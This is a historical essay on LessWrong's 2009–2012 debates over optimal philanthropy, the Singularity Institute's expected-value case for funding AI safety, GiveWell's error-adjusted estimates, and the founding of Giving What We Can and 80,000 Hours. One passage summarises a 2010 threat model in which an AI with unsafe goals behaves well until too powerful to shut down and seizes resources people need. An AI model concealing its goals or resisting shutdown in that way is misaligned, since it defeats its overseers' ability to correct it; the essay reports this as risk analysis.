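# Optimal philanthropy on LessWrong and the birth of effective altruism, 2009 to 2012

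## What did LessWrong mean by optimal philanthropy?

Optimal philanthropy means giving money where each dollar does the most good. Members of LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning well, used the phrase around 2010, often interchangeably with "efficient charity". Between 2009 and 2012 they argued at length over which charity met that standard. In the same years, philosophers and students in Oxford were founding organisations on much the same principle. The Oxford groups chose the name "effective altruism" in December 2011, and it replaced LessWrong's terms.

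LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality that began in November 2006 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, and the economist Robin Hanson as its main contributors. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky used his old posts to seed the new community blog. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he wanted a self-sustaining culture that would free him to do AI safety research and would keep finding people to train for it.

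The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which Yudkowsky had founded in 2000 and which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, already existed to do that research. Its aim was Friendly AI, meaning a very powerful AI whose goals are compatible with what humans want. People at SIAI regarded powerful AI without such goals as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. SIAI hosted LessWrong and raised money from its readers, and Yudkowsky, the forum's best-known writer, worked there. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which the institute published, lists him as a research fellow.

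The other organisation that came up whenever LessWrong users discussed charity was GiveWell, a US charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded in 2007. Its staff look for evidence that charities get results and recommend the few that meet their standard. GiveWell was small at the time, but in 2025 it directed about $427 million.

All these discussions use the concept of expected value. The expected value of a donation is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. A gift with a 10% chance of saving eleven lives has an expected value of 0.1 × 11 = 1.1 lives, so by this standard it is slightly better than a gift that is certain to save one life, though most people's instincts favor the certain one.

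### Warm feelings on a separate budget

Yudkowsky set out his view of charity in two posts on consecutive days, 31 March and 1 April 2009. In *Money: The Unit of Caring*, Yudkowsky (2009) took up an old economics puzzle about a lawyer who volunteers for an hour at a soup kitchen instead of working an extra hour and paying someone to work there for five. He argued that people have money so that each can do what they do best and pay specialists for the rest, and that anyone who wants a thing done, rather than wanting to take part in it, will use money. He allowed exceptions for people short of paid work, who may have only time to give, and for a lawyer who donates a solid block of legal work to a soup kitchen that needs it, since that uses the same skill clients pay for. In the comments, a volunteer for Wikipedia's parent charity added another exception. The volunteer said the charity welcomed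 money but valued people's time and knowledge more, and that its fundraisers deliberately sought many small donors over a few rich ones to protect editorial independence.

*Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* (Yudkowsky, 2009), posted the next day, dealt with the lawyer's feelings. People give partly for a warm glow ("fuzzies") and partly for status, as well as to do good, which Yudkowsky counted in notional units called "utilons". He advised buying each of the three separately, because he thought a single donation aimed at all of them would achieve none of them well. A new billionaire who wants the glow should find a poor student about to drop out of college and anonymously give her a cheque for $10,000. For status, the billionaire could give $100,000 to a fashionable technology prize. To do good, the billionaire should use cold calculation to find the charity that offers the greatest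 expected good per dollar. Yudkowsky wanted this part of the budget to be at least twenty times the amount spent on the glow.

Yudkowsky's advice is less demanding than it sounds, because it leaves room for some giving that doesn't maximise expected value. On a utilitarian forum three days after Yudkowsky's post, Tomasik (2009), in *Yudkowsky on "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately"*, pointed out that in theory utilitarians ought to maximise expected value with every donation, but suggested that it may be too much to ask people to do this with every cent.

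### A hundred dollars for an essay

Both posts assumed a reader who already knew the forum's jargon. In November 2010 a member called Roko wanted an article to send to a friend, a management consultant with good earning prospects who was thinking of moving into eco-tourism to make the world a better place. Nothing suitable existed, so Roko (2010), in *$100 for the Best Article on Efficient Charity*, asked for an article of under 1,800 words that would persuade an educated outsider. It had to avoid LessWrong jargon, even jargon linked to a post that explained it. Another member, jsalvatier, put up the $100.

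The entries came in slowly. One contestant pasted in the text of Giving What We Can, an Oxford society whose members pledge a tenth of their income, and admitted to plagiarism. Another used a throwaway account to keep the judging unbiased, and posted the essay in two parts because it exceeded the size limit for a comment. A commenter proposed questioning some readers about philanthropy, showing each group a different essay, questioning them again a week later and giving the prize to the essay that changed opinions most. Roko instead weighed members' comments and his own reading, and on 12 December he declared two joint winners: multifoliaterose, who was the mathematician Jonah Sinick, and the throwaway account, which belonged to Yvain, the pen name of Scott Alexander. Roko asked both to spend the money on themselves, because prizes would be useless as incentives if winners customarily gave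 them away.

### Alexander's Arctic shopping list

*Efficient Charity: Do Unto Others* (Alexander, 2010) introduces opportunity cost with the example of a traveller buying supplies for a dangerous Arctic expedition on a limited budget. Every dollar spent on a designer scarf is a dollar less for a parka. People see this trade-off immediately when their own lives are at stake, but Alexander argues that most donors miss it when they give to charity. His example is a British campaign in which 11,000 people gave £550,000 to keep a Turner watercolour, the *Blue Rigi*, in a UK museum. By his figures, the same money spent on sanitation in African villages would have saved about 1,200 lives. Most of the donors would agree that a thousand lives matter more than a painting, he argues, but they didn't realise they were choosing between the two.

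Citing GiveWell, he says that saving a child from malaria costs $5,000 with drugs and $500 with insecticide-treated bed nets, and he calls nets "the objectively right answer" for anyone who wants to save children. He concedes that comparing different causes is harder, and he leaves readers to weigh improving school marks against fighting tuberculosis or protecting rainforest. But he insists that one charity helps people most per dollar and that it should get the money.

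Many donors at the time looked for a charity with low overhead, the share of income spent on administration and fundraising, but overhead doesn't measure whether a charity's work is worth doing. Alexander's counterexample compares a charity that distributes nets, which needs $500 to save a life but loses half its income to overhead, with a charity that treats diarrhoea at $5,000 per life saved and has no overhead. If each received $10,000, the first would spend $5,000 on nets and save ten lives, while the second would save two.

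Alexander then reuses Yudkowsky's example of the lawyer, who now earns $1,000 an hour and is picking up litter on a beach. If he worked an hour of overtime instead, his pay would hire a hundred people at $10 each to pick up litter for an hour, or save two people from malaria. Alexander applies the same reasoning to whole careers, arguing that a lawyer who stays at the firm and donates may do more good than one who leaves for a non-profit, though the donor will look and feel less good. The Oxford groups later turned this into career advice under the name "earning to give".

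The figures date from 2010 and are now out of date. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved across its four recommended programmes, with nets at $5,500, eleven times Alexander's figure. At that cost, the lawyer would need to work five and a half hours of overtime to save one person. Preventive malaria medicine, at $4,000, is now slightly more cost-effective than nets. It is not the same programme as the drugs in the essay, but the reversal is a reason to be wary of the word "objectively". The original figures were also hard to reconcile with each other. Alexander's sanitation estimate works out at about £460 a life, yet he puts the cost of saving a child from diarrhoeal disease, the main result of bad sanitation, at $5,000. The argument can still hold, because it depends only on large differences between charities, not on any particular ranking.

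Alexander ends the essay by sending readers to GiveWell, and he never mentions SIAI. He posted it to LessWrong's main page on 24 December 2010. According to LessWrong's listing for that week, a $125,000 fundraising challenge for SIAI went up on the site two days later and drew 378 comments.

### Sinick and the price of a wish

Sinick, Alexander's co-winner, worked from annual reports. He had volunteered for GiveWell, which he disclosed, and had publicly criticised SIAI. In *Efficient Charity*, Sinick (2010) wrote about a charity that almost everybody likes, the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to children with life-threatening illnesses. In 2009 the foundation spent $203,865,550 and granted 13,471 wishes, an average of $15,134 a wish. Two in five were trips to Walt Disney World. The foundation put 76% of its revenue into programmes and held the top rating from Charity Navigator,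 which scored charities on their finances.

For $11,200, less than the price of a wish, Nurse-Family Partnership gave an inexperienced mother in the United States about three years of weekly visits from a nurse, which improved prenatal health and reduced childhood injuries. The contrast was sharper with VillageReach, then GiveWell's top-ranked charity for health in poor countries. VillageReach had reorganised the delivery of medical supplies in Cabo Delgado, a province of Mozambique, and the share of infants who received their third dose of the diphtheria-tetanus-pertussis vaccine rose from 68.9% to 95.4%. Sinick put the cost at $545 per infant life saved, so the price of one wish could save 27 lives. He added that even if VillageReach's managers embezzled 95% of the budget, it would still do far more good per dollar than Make-A-Wish. On his figures, saving a life would then cost $10,900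 ($545 divided by 0.05), which is still less than the price of a wish.

He was more careful than Alexander on two points. Past results don't show what another donation will achieve, so he checked that VillageReach could still use more money. It needed about $1.5 million and had raised at most a quarter of that. His career advice also depended on the person. High earners without rare skills should usually earn and donate, while people with low earning power who have skills that charities lack should work for charities.

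A commenter asked why anyone would pay for vaccinations when scalable public goods such as Wikipedia were so short of money. The reply was that public goods, such as reducing existential risk, probably do more good but are very hard to analyse, and "we just want a nice simple case to get people started on." This partly explains why two prize essays from a forum with such close ties to SIAI recommended nets and vaccines. In the comments on Alexander's essay, someone remarked that "a lot of us already agree" on the best charity, then went on to discuss the "mundane" options.

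### One best charity, and other complaints

Alexander's claim that a single charity deserves all the money provoked more argument than anything else in the essay. Commenters traced it to the economist Steven Landsburg, who had written in *Slate* that a donor who gives $100 to one charity has judged it the worthiest and should give it the next $100 too. Suppose two charities do *a* and *b* units of good per dollar, and a donor's few hundred dollars are too little to change either rate. Giving *x* dollars to the first and *y* to the second does *ax* + *by* units of good. For a fixed total, this is greatest when all the money goes to the charity with the higher rate.

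Several people objected that donors don't know these rates and so should hedge. Others replied that investors hedge because each further dollar is worth less to them than the last and a total loss would ruin them, whereas the hundredth child saved matters as much as the first. They concluded that a donor who is unsure of *a* and *b* should compare their expected values and still give everything to the charity with the higher one. In the contest thread, one defender of spreading donations offered a formula in which his personal satisfaction grew more and more slowly with the number of lives saved. It gave 65 units for saving 200 lives and 607 for saving 2,000, which is nearly proportional, and he conceded. He then admitted that he enjoyed giving to several charities and did not care that it saved fewer lives on average. Somebody suggested giving half as much, all of it to the best charity,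 and spending the rest on something nice.

Commenters found limits to Landsburg's rule. If everyone buys nets, the cost of saving another life with them might rise from $500 to $700, making a well that saves a life for $600 the better buy. Donors may also learn of such changes too late. One gave to VillageReach minutes before a GiveWell newsletter announced that the charity's funding gap had mostly closed. The rule holds for a small donor with up-to-date estimates, but it doesn't help the donor judge whether those estimates are reliable.

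Other readers of *Efficient Charity: Do Unto Others* wanted to give locally. One knew that nets would probably save more lives than her local food pantry, but she reasoned that strangers would pay for nets and nobody outside the town would pay for the pantry. She also gave to public radio and did not feel guilty about it, since the money came out of what she would otherwise spend on entertainment. A reply that appears to be Alexander's own granted much of this. It said that people have several desires, and that the essay took those as given and tried only to correct one obvious mistake in the part of the budget meant for helping others. This is a much more modest position than "only one best charity". It allows the radio donation, and perhaps the pantry too, provided the donor is honest about which desire each serves.

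Readers also objected to the example of the lawyer. In the contest version he worked for a "sleazy" firm, and one reader pointed out that such a firm might do harm that no donation makes up for. By December the firm was "high-powered", but the objection came up again. One commenter imagined a lawyer who jails two innocent people for six years each and donates $5,000, enough by the essay's figures to save ten lives. Another calculated a net loss of $457,000 by valuing each year of a rescued life at Liberia's income per head, $424, and each year in prison at an American's lost wages plus the cost of the cell. Measured in years instead of dollars, the lawyer's actions would save 450 years of life and put people in prison for 12.

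The last group of complaints was about the argument's effect on people who accept it. One reader warned that the lawyer on the beach, if told he is wasting his time, may just stop instead of going back to the office and writing a cheque. Another reported having already stopped: "I know I did."

### Muehlhauser's advice to human beings

In July 2011, Luke Muehlhauser, who became SIAI's executive director later that year, approached the same difficulty through psychology in a LessWrong post, "Optimal Philanthropy for Human Beings". He drew lessons for donors and fundraisers from research on giving. Giving tends to make people happier, so he advised donors to pick an excellent charity in advance and give when in a good mood. People are also more willing to give away money they don't yet have. In one study, fundraisers asked some donors to raise their monthly gifts immediately and others to raise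 them in two months. A year later, the increase was 32% higher in the second group.

His oddest finding was that charities should ask for time before they ask for money. Researchers paid students $10 for taking part in a study about HopeLab, a charity for chronically ill children, and left a donation box by the door. On average, students first asked to volunteer gave $5.85, those asked for nothing gave $4.42, and those first asked for money gave $3.07.

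Muehlhauser in effect reversed Yudkowsky's advice. Yudkowsky wanted people to spend separately on feeling good and on doing good, while Muehlhauser wanted them to get the good feeling from efficient donations so that they would keep making them. It is doubtful that efficient donations have this effect. Commenters asked whether findings about ordinary donors apply to people who choose charities by calculation, and whether giving to something as abstract as SIAI makes people as happy as giving to an animal shelter. None of the studies he cited had tested that.

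He also thought that spreading the idea might do more good than any single donation, since each person persuaded could do ten or even a thousand times as much good with the same money. He suggested that readers too busy to help could at least get a credit card that donates to charity. His own card sent its 1% to 10% cash back to SIAI.

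## Why did some donors think SIAI was the best charity, and was the arithmetic sound?

Donors who chose SIAI over bed nets followed the same rule as the prize essayists, but they thought even a small chance of preventing human extinction outweighed anything else a donation could do. One donor on a utilitarian forum conceded that powerful AI might be highly improbable, that SIAI would probably have a minuscule influence on it and that Friendly AI might be a pipe dream, but still leaned towards SIAI because the stakes were so large. SIAI's own researchers did not think the chances were that small.

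### From machine intelligence to a donation

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gave the institute's case in a few pages. Carl Shulman was then a visiting fellow at SIAI, and another co-author, Anna Salamon, was on its research staff. The paper began with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a machine clever enough to improve its own design would then see further improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The paper argued that such a machine would be dangerous even if it bore people no ill will, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and people need those to live. An AI with unsafe goals might also behave well until it was too powerful for its makers to shut down.

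They thought all this might happen faster than anyone could prepare for it. An AI's progress would slow once it ran out of easy improvements. But they expected software to be the bottleneck, so when somebody wrote the right program, there might already be enough cheap hardware to run many fast copies of it. Their guess about the bottleneck has held up poorly, since AI has advanced largely through huge increases in computing power. They gave no date, and argued only that nobody could rule out powerful AI within a few decades.

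Salamon had made much the same argument in October 2009 in *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, her opening talk at the Singularity Summit, SIAI's annual conference. She argued against the hope that a powerful AI would ignore people as people ignore ants. Humans have left fewer things alone as they have learned more ways to use them, she said, and a smarter being would find uses for nearly everything. She was more hopeful about design. Engineers can build a bridge without predicting how every possible bridge would behave, and she argued that AI researchers would likewise need to understand only the one mind they built.

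The 2010 paper expressed doubt that governments could enforce a worldwide ban on AI, given its benefits and the advantage it would give to whoever had it. It called for research on how an AI could keep benevolent goals while rewriting its own code. SIAI was too small to do all this research, so it planned to "get the ball rolling" with papers, conferences and visiting fellows. For a donor, this plan is the weakest part of the argument, because someone could accept all the earlier steps and still not know whether another conference would help. The paper does not estimate how much a dollar would reduce the risk, and it invites readers to send in cost-benefit analyses.

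### Eight hundred lives for $100

In the last talk of the 2009 summit, Salamon had already presented what she called a back-of-the-envelope calculation of how many lives people's time and money could save. The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine that blogged from the audience, reported her two main inputs: a 7% risk from AI, which the blogger took to mean a 7% chance of the world ending, and about 7 billion lives affected. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of 490 million lives. After some further steps, Salamon told the audience, and repeated on a slide, that half a day of a person's time would save about 800 lives and that $100 of funding would save about as many.

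The result is so large because of the estimated effect of each dollar, not the size of the risk or the population. If $100 prevents 800 of 490 million expected deaths, it removes about one part in 600,000 of the whole danger. At that rate, $61 million would remove all of it. Salamon didn't need the rate to hold for that long, because the first dollars spent on a neglected problem may achieve much more than later ones. But she had far less evidence for the effect of a dollar than for the size of the world's population, and her answer is no more reliable than her estimate of that effect.

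In the Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, an attendee described her talk as being about how much time to spend thinking about what to think about. His one quibble was that she had left out the value of the AIs' own lives. According to The New Atlantis, she concluded that people should think "damn hard" about the benefits and risks, and should fund AI research and SIAI. So she was estimating the value of spending $100 on making advanced AI go well, and SIAI was one place to send the money.

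That distinction caused a quarrel in 2013, after the blogger Alexander Kruel attributed to Salamon the claim that each dollar donated to the institute saved eight lives. A defender objected that she had not been talking specifically about donations to the institute and had attached warnings to the number. She had told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, but then said that the bargain seemed robust and that assuming a slower arrival of powerful AI might make it only about ten times worse. Kruel therefore reported her figure fairly, but tied it to SIAI more closely than she had. Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, complained about the missing context but said he definitely disagreed that the estimate was robust. Salamon agreed with him and wrote that her estimate of what a donation achieves had fallen since 2009 but was still high.

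### The fundraisers and the one-in-a-billion chance

SIAI presented itself as optimal philanthropy in two fundraising drives, in December 2010 and July 2011. In each, major donors promised to match up to $125,000 of other people's gifts. The July appeal told readers they could double their impact, but this was true only if the matching donors would otherwise have kept their money. It also quoted Peter Thiel, a PayPal co-founder and SIAI donor, who called the institute "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy". The backers included John Salvatier, who had put up the $100 for the essay on efficient charity, and Clippy, a LessWrong account whose owner posed as an AI that cares only about paperclips. SIAI listed recent achievements such as a conference, three book chapters and help with a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, but it did not estimate lives saved per dollar.

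LessWrong members brought up Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar that summer. Peter Wildeford called it "an awful, awful lot" and said he would give to SIAI if it was true. Another member thought that any back-of-the-envelope calculation that gave such a result was probably wrong. A third, who hadn't watched the talk, converted the figure into odds. Eight lives out of 7 billion is about a one-in-a-billion cut in the chance of extinction for each dollar. At that rate, doubling the institute's annual budget of about $500,000 for one year would have roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving humanity, if the extra dollars did as much good as the earlier ones. The commenter wouldn't grant an organisation odds that high merely for saying it worked on extinction, but he didn't find them obviously crazy.

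Someone else went further and said that no credible method could produce a figure ten times lower. A sceptic replied that people should initially consider eight lives per dollar very unlikely, and that believing sketchy arguments with extreme conclusions is generally a bad policy. The sceptic guessed that even unlimited funding for research on existential risks would reduce the total risk by only about 1%. This guess is compatible with Salamon's number. One percent of 7 billion is 70 million lives, so a fund could save eight lives with every dollar until it had spent almost $9 million, or about 17 years of SIAI's budget.

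Other people's calculations are better evidence of how little the method could settle. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* assumed a 10% risk from AI and that a hundred good papers, at $100,000 each, would persuade the 30% of researchers who ignored safety but were open to argument. The risk removed per dollar is then 0.1 × 0.3 ÷ $10,000,000, or three in a billion. The post put this at "a little over two" lives per dollar, but with 7 billion people alive the correct figure is 21. The wrong answer looks no less plausible than the right one, even though it is off by a factor of ten, which is a bad sign for the whole exercise. The writer distrusted the model anyway because the result was so enormous.

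Salamon's talk also inspired a LessWrong member to write *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*. He gave a 20% chance to a world where intelligence is a well-defined quantity and AI arrives fast, and a 60% chance to one where intelligence is messy and AI arrives slowly. He thought SIAI's work would help in the first world. In the second, it would divert attention from the kind of AI that people were actually going to build, and a donation might do slight harm.

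The possibility that a project does harm matters more than the size of any one guess. In an earlier thread, a commenter argued that nobody could tell whether campaigns against nuclear weapons made nuclear war more or less likely, so their expected value was zero. Someone replied that the risk of backfiring rarely cancels the benefit exactly. If a project has a 0.2% chance of preventing extinction and a 0.1% chance of causing it, half the expected value remains. Even with a 0.198% chance of causing it, a hundredth remains, which could still be more than the value of an ordinary charity. But this argument works only if the project is more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it. The first commenter exempted SIAI from the objection, arguing that other people would build AI anyway, with less care.

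### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky mentioned in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that GiveWell's followers had been asking for some time what it thought of SIAI. In August 2011 he published GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a general answer to people who choose charities by multiplying guesses together. His examples included people who had told him that charities working against extinction must be the best, since "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

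Karnofsky accepted expected value as a goal but objected to treating a rough estimate of it as if it were a solid one. Suppose one restaurant has three reviews averaging five stars and another has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. A beer-rating website he cited adjusts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary average reviews, of 3.66 stars each, to every beer's real ones. By that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

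The average rating is serving here as a prior, meaning what one believes about a quantity before seeing a particular estimate of it. Charities don't come with a count of reviews, so Karnofsky used the spread of the likely errors. He asked Dario Amodei, who much later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to write up the mathematics. Assume that the values of possible actions follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*, and that an estimate *X* has a normally distributed error with standard deviation *e*. The best estimate after taking both into account is

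*X* × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

With *s* = 1 and *X* = 10, an error of 1 halves the estimate to 5, while an error of 10 reduces it to 10/101, or about 0.1. An error of 10 means the true value could easily be zero or twice the original estimate.

Karnofsky used this to argue against a practice he often saw, where people discount a wild estimate by some large-sounding factor and find that it still exceeds the alternatives. The table compares a 99.99% discount with his adjustment when the error is as large as the estimate.

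| Claimed value | After a 99.99% discount | After Karnofsky's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

A bigger claim is still worth more after the fixed discount, but it is worth less after Karnofsky's adjustment. In the LessWrong version of the post, he offered this as a new solution to Pascal's Mugging, the problem that a tiny probability of an enormous payoff can seem to outweigh every ordinary consideration. In the usual story, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people by magic. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. If Karnofsky is right, naming a larger number makes the threat less persuasive.

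Karnofsky soon had a good example from global health. Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) of Giving What We Can had recommended a deworming charity based on a published estimate of $3.40 per year of healthy life. Crouch argued that even if 26% of the charity's spending achieved nothing, the cost would rise only to $4.60. His calculation allowed for wasted spending but still assumed that the $3.40 was right. The month after Karnofsky's post, GiveWell reported spreadsheet errors in a deworming estimate from the same publication, and the corrected figure was about a hundred times higher.

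### Was SIAI a Pascal's Mugging?

Leading people at SIAI also rejected the argument that any tiny chance is enough. Yudkowsky named Pascal's Mugging in 2007 and described it as an unsolved problem in decision theory. He wrote in 2013 that he had always turned down such wagers for practical reasons, and that people who build their lives around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff are almost certainly doomed. Salamon's calculation began from a 7% risk, which is far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's Mugging.

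A single dollar's one-in-a-billion effect does look like a Pascal's mugging, but so does any small contribution to a large undertaking. One vote has a tiny chance of deciding a national election, yet people don't usually call voting a Pascal's mugging. The LessWrong sceptic felt, to his own confusion, that it mattered whether society as a whole could reduce the risk by a lot or only by a little. He had a point, because if everyone's combined efforts could make a real difference, as Salamon's figures implied, each donor funds a small share of something substantial.

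The charge that SIAI's estimate was too rough to use is harder to answer. *error adjusted expected value* (2011), a post on a philosophy blog, welcomed Karnofsky's argument because the blogger had long doubted that a guessed chance of some future technology destroying the world should count as much as an equal but well-established chance of an asteroid strike.

### Replies to the formula

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, agreed that rough estimates need adjusting and said his group had long done so informally. But he thought the bell curve was the wrong shape for cases like Pascal's Mugging. On a bell curve, the chance of an action ten standard deviations better than average is less than one in 10²², so the prior all but rules out a great success before anyone looks at the evidence. Yet great successes do occur, such as the eradication of smallpox, and the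 costs per life in the prize essays differ by far more than a bell curve would suggest. Karnofsky answered that most of his argument did not depend on the curve.

He had noted that the same method works on logarithms, which allow for such large differences, though the results are then less dramatic. Suppose that charities typically differ from the average by a factor of 10, and that someone estimates one of them at 1,000 times the average, with a likely error that is also a factor of 10. The adjustment cuts the estimate heavily, to about 30 times the average, but the charity is still a very good place to give.

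The result then depends heavily on the prior. David Barry, a reader of GiveWell's blog, started from a published figure of $100 per life saved by treating a parasitic disease, and assumed this was a charity among the best 5%. The typical such charity would then save a life for $4,500 if the middle 95% span a ten-thousandfold range of cost-effectiveness, or for $260 if they span a tenfold range. Barry later realised that he had forgotten to adjust the $100 figure.

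The same exercise can make SIAI look better or worse than ordinary aid, depending on how good one assumes the average charity is. At Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar, SIAI would save a life for 12.5 cents, about 4,400 times better than the $545 that Sinick gave for VillageReach. The calculation assumes that charities typically vary by a factor of 10, that Salamon's estimate may be off by a factor of 100 in either direction, and that the VillageReach figure is exact. If the average charity is as good as VillageReach, SIAI comes out about five times better. If the average charity is a hundred times worse than VillageReach, which is closer to what GiveWell believed, SIAI comes out about seven times worse than VillageReach. Karnofsky admitted that he could not usefully say what the right prior was, and preferred to rely on intuition and several independent lines of evidence.

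Salamon had counted only people already alive. Counting everyone who might live if humanity survives makes the estimated benefit many orders of magnitude larger, and some donors concluded that no aid charity could do as much good. Shulman pointed out that a huge future raises the value of ordinary aid too, because healthier and richer societies may cope a little better with later dangers. If a dollar of aid reduces the risk of extinction by a thousandth as much as a dollar given to SIAI, then SIAI is at most a thousand times better, however many people the future might hold. Karnofsky was unwilling to put even rough numbers on that future. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, Karnofsky (2014) said he had "no clue" how likely people were to colonise the stars or how much it would be worth if they did.

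Sinick and Amodei argued about what a donor should do in the meantime. Sinick thought explicit calculation was essential, because causes may differ by many orders of magnitude and people's intuition often misses this. Amodei replied that a detailed model adds little when nobody understands a danger well enough to act on it. He took asteroids and nuclear war seriously, but thought most of the extreme technologies people worried about were poorly understood and fairly far off. He doubted he would ever face a practical choice between a charity that reduces existential risk and one that fights poverty.

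## How did the Oxford groups begin, and how did effective altruism get its name?

Nearly two years before he argued with Karnofsky about bell curves, Toby Ord calculated how much of his future salary he could give away. He was a postdoctoral researcher in ethics at Oxford, earning £33,000 a year. He expected to earn about £1.5 million by retirement, and thought he could give away £1 million of it if he kept living like a student. When he argued about ethics as an undergraduate, friends would ask why he didn't just give all his money to people starving in Africa. They meant to show that his position was absurd, but he came to find the idea increasingly sensible, according to Philanthropy Impact's *Academic leads 'giving revolution' by pledging £1m of future earnings to charity*.

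Ord then worked out what the money could buy. Britain's health service would pay up to £30,000 for a year of healthy life, and he estimated that the most efficient programmes in poor countries achieved the same for £2. At that price, £1 million would buy 500,000 years of healthy life. In *Dr. Toby Ord*, an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, he pointed out that the effects of giving more and giving better multiply, so someone who gives ten times as much to a charity a hundred times as effective does a thousand times as much good.

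The £2 figure was probably far too low. One of his examples was treating intestinal worms, and £2 was then close to the $3.40 estimate for deworming. GiveWell later found errors that had made that estimate about a hundred times too low. If his figure was too low by the same factor, his £1 million would buy 5,000 years of healthy life, which is still about 150 times what the health service would get for the money.

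### A pledge against poverty

Strangers who read about Ord's plan online wrote to ask how they could join, "but there was nothing to join." In November 2009 he launched Giving What We Can at Balliol College with his wife, Bernadette Young, a doctor in training, and William MacAskill, a younger philosopher. At the launch Ord handed the head of a charity that treats people for parasitic worms a cheque for £10,000 he had saved as a student. The first members included the philosopher Peter Singer, who had argued since 1972 that anyone who would ruin a suit to save a drowning child should also give up luxuries to save children far away.

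Cherwell's *Oxford academic promises £1m to charity* printed the original pledge. Until they retired, members would give "at least ten percent" of what they earned to whichever organisations could use it most effectively "to fight poverty in the developing world". They made the pledge "freely, openly, and without regret".

Giving What We Can reported that after a year it had 64 members, who had pledged $21 million, or about $330,000 each. The total was a forecast of what they would give over their working lives. BBC News' *Toby Ord* reported in December 2010 that Ord had already given £10,000 of his earnings in the past year, as well as £15,000 of savings. Two years later, according to Giving What We Can's *The Sunday Times* (2012), the pledges had reached £62.4 million.

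The pledge excluded donors who preferred to give to SIAI or an animal charity. In the first half of 2014, the society changed the aim to helping people in developing countries "now and in the years to come". Members could then support work to prevent human extinction if they thought this was the best way to help those people. Around the end of that year, the society opened the pledge to any cause. Some members had objected that the society would lose its broad appeal, because almost everyone who is serious about morality approves of fighting poverty. The staff wanted one promise that all effective altruists could make, and said they would continue to assess only poverty charities. Giving What We Can's *What is the Pledge?* still has the wider aim, to "improve the lives of others".

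### Bankers and aid workers

Ord's talks also won over Ben Todd, then an Oxford student, who took the pledge. In February 2011 Todd and MacAskill quietly started a second project, High Impact Careers, to advise people on doing good through their work. They relaunched it publicly that autumn as 80,000 Hours, roughly the length of a career at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. According to 80,000 Hours, the name came from a paper by MacAskill on replaceability.

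Replaceability is the idea that the good you do by taking a job is only the good that the next candidate would not have done. Suppose an aid worker helps 100 people a year and the runner-up would have helped 90. By taking the job, the aid worker helps ten more people, plus or minus whatever difference the runner-up makes elsewhere. If a banker gives away half their salary, nearly the whole donation counts, because the next candidate would probably have kept the money. This argument was a large part of the case for earning to give.

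The argument depends on how good the next-best candidate is. If a charity can't find anyone else with the right skills, the person it hires makes a large difference, as Sinick had acknowledged in his prize essay. MacAskill also used replaceability to answer people who thought that lucrative jobs do harm. If another lawyer would have done the same damage, turning the job down prevents very little of it. This reply fails if the altruist is better at the harmful work than the person who would otherwise have done it.

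A November 2011 post called *New website on careers for optimal philanthropy* introduced the site to LessWrong. It said the project aimed to tell people that they could do more good as a banker or entrepreneur than as an aid worker. A member of the site's web team asked for criticism, given the "significant overlap of interests", and the replies included complaints about the sound quality of the introductory video. A reader about to choose a degree asked if banking really was the best option, and somebody recommended a careers session over Skype with Carl Shulman, the co-author of SIAI's 2010 paper.

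80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* counted 107 people whose career plans had shifted by at least 20%, plausibly because of the organisation, with 14 in 2011, 34 in 2012 and 59 in 2013. The definition leaves a lot to judgement, and the organisation was assessing itself. 80,000 Hours later became less keen on earning to give. EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* dates this change to around 2015 and partly attributes it to rich donors, who had made money easier to find than skilled people. One of these donors was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt in 2022.

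### Nine people out of 26

Some people in Oxford were concerned about extinction from the start, though Giving What We Can's website gave little sign of it. When Ord launched Giving What We Can, a society to fight poverty, he was working at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied existential risk. Shulman was 80,000 Hours' director of careers research in early 2012. The titles of his six posts there mention salaries, start-ups, software engineering, science and the odds of becoming prime minister, but not AI.

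In November 2012 MacAskill asked LessWrong's readers for money. His post, *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity* (MacAskill, 2012), argued that a dollar spent on persuading people to give could raise several dollars for good charities. Volunteers had put time worth $170,000 into Giving What We Can, and its members had given $1.7 million to recommended charities and pledged a further $68 million. After allowing for people who would have given anyway or who would drop out, MacAskill estimated that each dollar's worth of volunteer time had raised $8 in actual donations and $130 in future ones, so about 94% of the estimated return had yet to arrive. One commenter said he would be surprised if most people who were earning to give were still doing so in five years.

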